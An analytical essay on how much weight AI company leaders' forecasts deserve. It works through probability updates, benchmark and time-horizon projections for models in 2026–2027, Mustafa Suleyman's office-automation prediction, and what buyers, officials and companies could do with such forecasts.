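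The last column is easy to forget. If a leader nearly always boasts when things are going well, silence is stronger evidence of trouble than a boast would be of success. This holds only if the silence has no other explanation, such as a lawyer's advice before a share sale.

Nobody can observe what leaders would have said if the facts had been different, but their record gives a rough idea. Of the eleven company predictions graded earlier, five came true in some form, which is odds of 5 to 6. If an outsider extending trends would have given them an average chance of 40%, or odds of 4 to 6, then the leaders' speeches would have raised the odds by a factor of 1.25. That is only a little more than the factor of 1 for speeches they would have made either way. Eleven cases are very few, and the 40% is an assumption because no outsider recorded such forecasts at the time.

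Counting several speeches separately can overstate the evidence. Three independent speeches, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise a probability of 40% to 69%. But company leaders read the same research and court the same investors, so three matching forecasts may add little more than one. A speech adds nothing if the speaker got the date from a trend that the listener has already used. Schrittwieser's prediction of eight-hour tasks came largely from such a trend.

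### Will the chatbots of December 2026 look laughably bad a year later?

In a present-day version of Lightcap's claim, the old system is the best model that any paying customer can use on 31 December 2026, and the new system is the best one they can use on 31 December 2027. Models that companies keep to themselves don't count. The chances in the table are judgements, and a reasonable reader could differ by ten percentage points or more on some of them.

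| Reading | Test | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Far weaker on hard tasks | On tasks chosen in advance, the old model completes at most 10% and the new one more than half | 35% |
| Rarely preferred | The old model wins fewer than one blind vote in ten against the new one | Under 1% |
| Too unreliable to use | Most people who relied on the old model for a job would now refuse to use it for that job | 5% for conversation, 30% for agents |
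| Embarrassing in hindsight | Most people whom its answers impressed in 2026 find the same answers, unlabelled, embarrassing | 10% for everyday requests, 40% for long professional tasks |

Going from 10% to 50% takes about 22 ECI points on a benchmark with the same slope as in the earlier examples (*a* = 0.1). At the established rate of 14 points a year, that would take 19 months, and the new model would score 31% at the deadline. If the whole field sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, the score would be about 61%. If progress slowed to half the established rate, it would be 18%. The forecast on hard tasks therefore depends mostly on whether the acceleration is real and spreads to publicly available models.

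The tasks used to judge the forecast have to be chosen now. Someone who picks a benchmark in December 2027 will almost certainly find one that improved a lot, and could use it to declare the forecast a success whatever happened on other tasks. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, for example, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% within a few months of 2026.

Time horizons suggest a less dramatic change. Todd expects an 80% horizon of about six hours at the end of 2026. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow sevenfold in a year, so a model released a year later would have a horizon of about 41 hours, or a working week. But METR finds that recent models' success rates fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.1 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%, which implies a slope (β) of at most 0.84. With that slope, the older model would still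 complete about 44% of the week-long tasks on which the newer one succeeds 80% of the time. Few employers would find the older model laughably bad, though they would prefer the newer one.

Users' votes are far from meeting the test. The best rating on Arena rose by 58 points in the year to May 2026 and by 24 in the following half-year. An old model would still get 43% of the votes against a new one rated 50 points higher. Even if the new model led by 120 points, which was the gain in the year after Lightcap's remark, the old one would get a third.

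How much better reliability matters depends on what people use the model for. Someone who asks questions and checks the answers will notice only a modest improvement, but a failed agent task can waste hours. If the log-odds of success kept rising as they did from March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents would complete about 53% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in December 2026 and 87% a year later. A manager used to one failure in eight might well refuse to go back to an agent that fails almost half the time. However, extending one company's internal figures this far is risky, and they cover only AI research.

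If a company leader repeats Lightcap's line this winter, these estimates should hardly change, because Altman has already said much the same about GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to check the forecast should save a few hundred answers from the best models of December 2026, along with that month's Arena ratings and ECI scores, because Arena and Epoch both recalculate old scores and companies withdraw old models.

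### Suleyman's forecast about office work

In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples of people who sit at a computer, and predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* and TechRadar quote the same words.

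Suleyman had said that "most" white-collar "tasks" would be automated, but other reports exaggerated his claim. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, said that "all white-collar work" would be automated, and Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* said he had claimed that AI would replace office workers.

His deadline is August 2027, the later end of his range counted from February. "Fully automated" could mean that AI is able to do most of these tasks without help, or that offices are actually using it to do them. These two outcomes have very different chances of happening.

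The usage claim is almost certain to fail. According to Angelo, lawyers and accountants were still trying AI out on jobs such as document review in February, with marginal gains in productivity. In a March study described by NDTV, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found that language models could in theory help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but their measure of actual use at work covered only 33%. These are among the occupations where people use AI most, and the measure includes tasks that AI only helps with.

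Todd forecasts that AI will assist with 12% of work across the whole American economy by 2027. Even if all of that is desk work, and desk work is only a third of the total, AI would assist with 36% of desk work. That is well short of "most", and assistance is much less than full automation, so a chance of about 1% seems generous.

The capability claim is more plausible. *2027. gads varētu kļūt par pagrieziena punktu darba tirgū*, a Latvian news report from Jauns.lv, says that in November the AI Futures Project gave up to a 65% chance that AI able to automate most office tasks would exist before 2028. The end of 2027 is four months after Suleyman's deadline, and the group expects faster progress than most forecasters do. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours, and models are much weaker when operating a computer by sight, which many office tasks require.

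The word "fully" also makes the forecast harder to meet. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has dictated to his computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. Inc. Russia reports that one version of his software came with a promise of 99% accuracy, but he still had to reread every email because the remaining 1% could change the meaning. Small errors can matter this much in many legal and accounting tasks too, so forecasts about them are more like the self-driving promises than ordinary AI forecasts. A chance of about 25% for August 2027 is reasonable, between the 13% suggested by those promises and the AI Futures Project's 65%.

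Suleyman's forecast adds little to that. In the same interview, he presented Microsoft's plan to build leading models of its own, so he had a reason to make the technology sound close and valuable. He had also been wrong about hallucinations. If there was an 80% chance he would make a true forecast of this kind and a 70% chance he would make a false one, the fact that he made it raises the probability that it is true from 25% to 28%.

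In June, an interviewer on The Verge's podcast Decoder asked Suleyman whether he still stood by the timeline (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*). He answered that he had said tasks and "that does not mean jobs". He was right about his wording, but he didn't repeat the date. Speaking of automation more generally, he added, "We can quibble over the timelines", and mentioned periods from a few years to 20. He was now talking about whole jobs as well, so this wasn't clearly a retraction.

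By October, Suleyman was sharing a much lower number. Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* reports that he posted a summary of an essay by Acemoglu, who expects AI to replace about 5% of human work within ten years. The post also called Americans' worries about their jobs "overblown". Suleyman was summarizing someone else's essay from a magazine that Microsoft publishes, so the 5% may not be his own forecast.

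Acemoglu's arithmetic shows how the two numbers could fit together. According to Inc. Russia, he estimates that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the American economy. Judging by how slowly electricity and computers spread, he expects companies to automate only a quarter of that within ten years:

20% × 1/4 = 5%

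Suleyman may have meant that offices would hand most such tasks to AI by August 2027. AI would then have to take over more than 10% of all work in 18 months, twice what Acemoglu expects in a decade. If Suleyman meant only that AI would be able to do the tasks by then, his forecast and Acemoglu's differ by just a few years.

Acemoglu calls his figure rough and concedes that models have improved faster than he expected. In *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda* (Mint, 2024), he warned that developers have an interest in making breakthroughs seem imminent. He supported this with the 1970 quotation that Minsky denied saying, so sceptics' evidence needs checking too.

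Other leaders changed their tone too. *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* (Dellinger, 2026) dates the shift to the few months before June, and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) calls Suleyman the latest to walk back his remarks. The models improved during those months, so weaker technology can't explain the softer message. Decoder's interviewer suggested that public anger was the reason, but Suleyman denied that his beliefs had changed. If the interviewer was right, neither the February forecast nor the later reassurance should change anyone's estimate much.

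Under Todd's rule, forecasts take one to three times as long as predicted to come true (a slip ratio of one to three). For Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months, that gives a range from February 2027 (12 months × 1) to August 2030 (18 months × 3). The forecast can be graded a hit or a miss in August 2027, and the rule can be judged in August 2030.

### Where the discount breaks down

A slip ratio from short forecasts may not suit long ones. Suppose leaders' forecasts always come true about a year late, however far ahead they look. A six-month forecast would then take 18 months, a ratio of 3, but a five-year forecast would take six years, a ratio of 1.2. Suleyman's 18-month forecast would take 30 months, until August 2028. Nobody has enough data to tell whether delays grow in proportion to the forecast or stay roughly constant. The rule is also useless for wide ranges. Applied to Amodei's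 warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear in one to five years, it gives a range from May 2026 to May 2040.

Predictions that never come true have no slip ratio, so a rule based on fulfilled predictions doesn't account for them. Musk's deadline for a million robotaxis was 20 months away when he set it. Tripling that period would have moved the deadline to April 2024, which would also have been wrong. The range for Suleyman's forecast should therefore come with a separate estimate of the chance that it comes true by August 2030. That chance is still low for the usage claim.

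A fixed discount also fails if the pace of progress changes. Suppose a leader usually predicts half the time needed, so work forecast to take 12 months takes 24. If progress doubles in speed just after the forecast, the work takes 12 months and the leader is right. If progress slows to half its speed, the work takes 48 months. People who discounted OpenAI's forecasts about mathematics in 2025 failed to allow for this kind of speedup. Redoing the trend estimate every few months is safer than always multiplying leaders' timelines by the same number.

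### Decisions for users, buyers and officials

A forecast is useful only if it can change what someone does. Most individual users can pay by the month and switch when a better model appears, so they lose little by waiting. Tasks that failed a few months ago are worth retrying, because an old failure is weak evidence about a new model. Workarounds for today's flaws aren't worth weeks of work to someone who expects rapid progress, though they will stay useful longer if progress turns out slower.

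A company buying AI has more at stake. Suppose a yearly contract costs $100,000 and a three-year contract costs $80,000 a year, a saving of $60,000 in total. If a rival releases a much better model within a year, being locked in will cost the buyer $150,000 in lost work. The long contract is worth signing only if

*p* × $150,000 < $60,000

where *p* is the chance of such a release, so the threshold is 40%. At exactly 40%, the buyer is indifferent. An enthusiastic speech that raises the chance to 50% makes yearly contracts better by $15,000, and a precise statement that raises it to 80% makes them better by $60,000. At a starting chance of 10%, the enthusiastic speech would raise it only to 14%, and the buyer should sign the long contract anyway.

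Buyers can also make the seller bear some of the risk by asking for a contract that lets them cancel if a promised ability doesn't arrive by a given date. If the seller refuses, that is evidence that it doubts its own forecast.

Officials have to consider unlikely outcomes that would do great harm. If AI took over most office tasks by August 2027, governments would need to support large numbers of unemployed people within months. If it happened over ten or 20 years, retraining would matter more. If it never happened, an expensive emergency programme would have been a waste. It makes sense to prepare cheap measures now and decide in advance what evidence would trigger the expensive ones.

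Employment data is a better trigger than a speech. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI since late 2022, but tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers in those occupations. A sharp fall in that hiring would be an early warning. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by NDTV, economists thought that if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, the share of American adults working or looking for work could fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. That would be a huge change, but governments would have far longer than 18 months to respond.

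### What companies could publish

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says he wants short-term forecasts from Anthropic, such as which kinds of software engineering AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. If Anthropic also thinks the share of code written by AI is important, he suggests that the company publish that figure in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, and explain exactly what it counted.

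A useful forecast might read: "By 31 December 2027, the best model we sell will complete at least 60% of 200 accounting tasks without help. An outside evaluator will choose the tasks from real firms' work and grade the results. We put the chance at 70%." The company should publish the current model's score on similar tasks with the forecast, so readers can see how much improvement it expects. It should also keep that model available to researchers until the deadline.

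If a forecast would reveal secrets to competitors, a company could instead publish a hash of it, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a different document that gives the same code, so when the company later released the forecast, outsiders could confirm that it hadn't changed. Adding random text to the document before hashing it would stop rivals from guessing its contents. A published hash would have removed the doubt about when OpenAI made its predictions for GPT-4. The company would have to reveal every forecast it had hashed, because otherwise it could show only the successes.

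Outsiders couldn't learn much about a company's accuracy from one forecast a year. With 20 graded forecasts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and with 60 it is about 13. A company that published 20 a year would need three years to build even a moderately informative record, though Brier scores would make better use of its stated probabilities.
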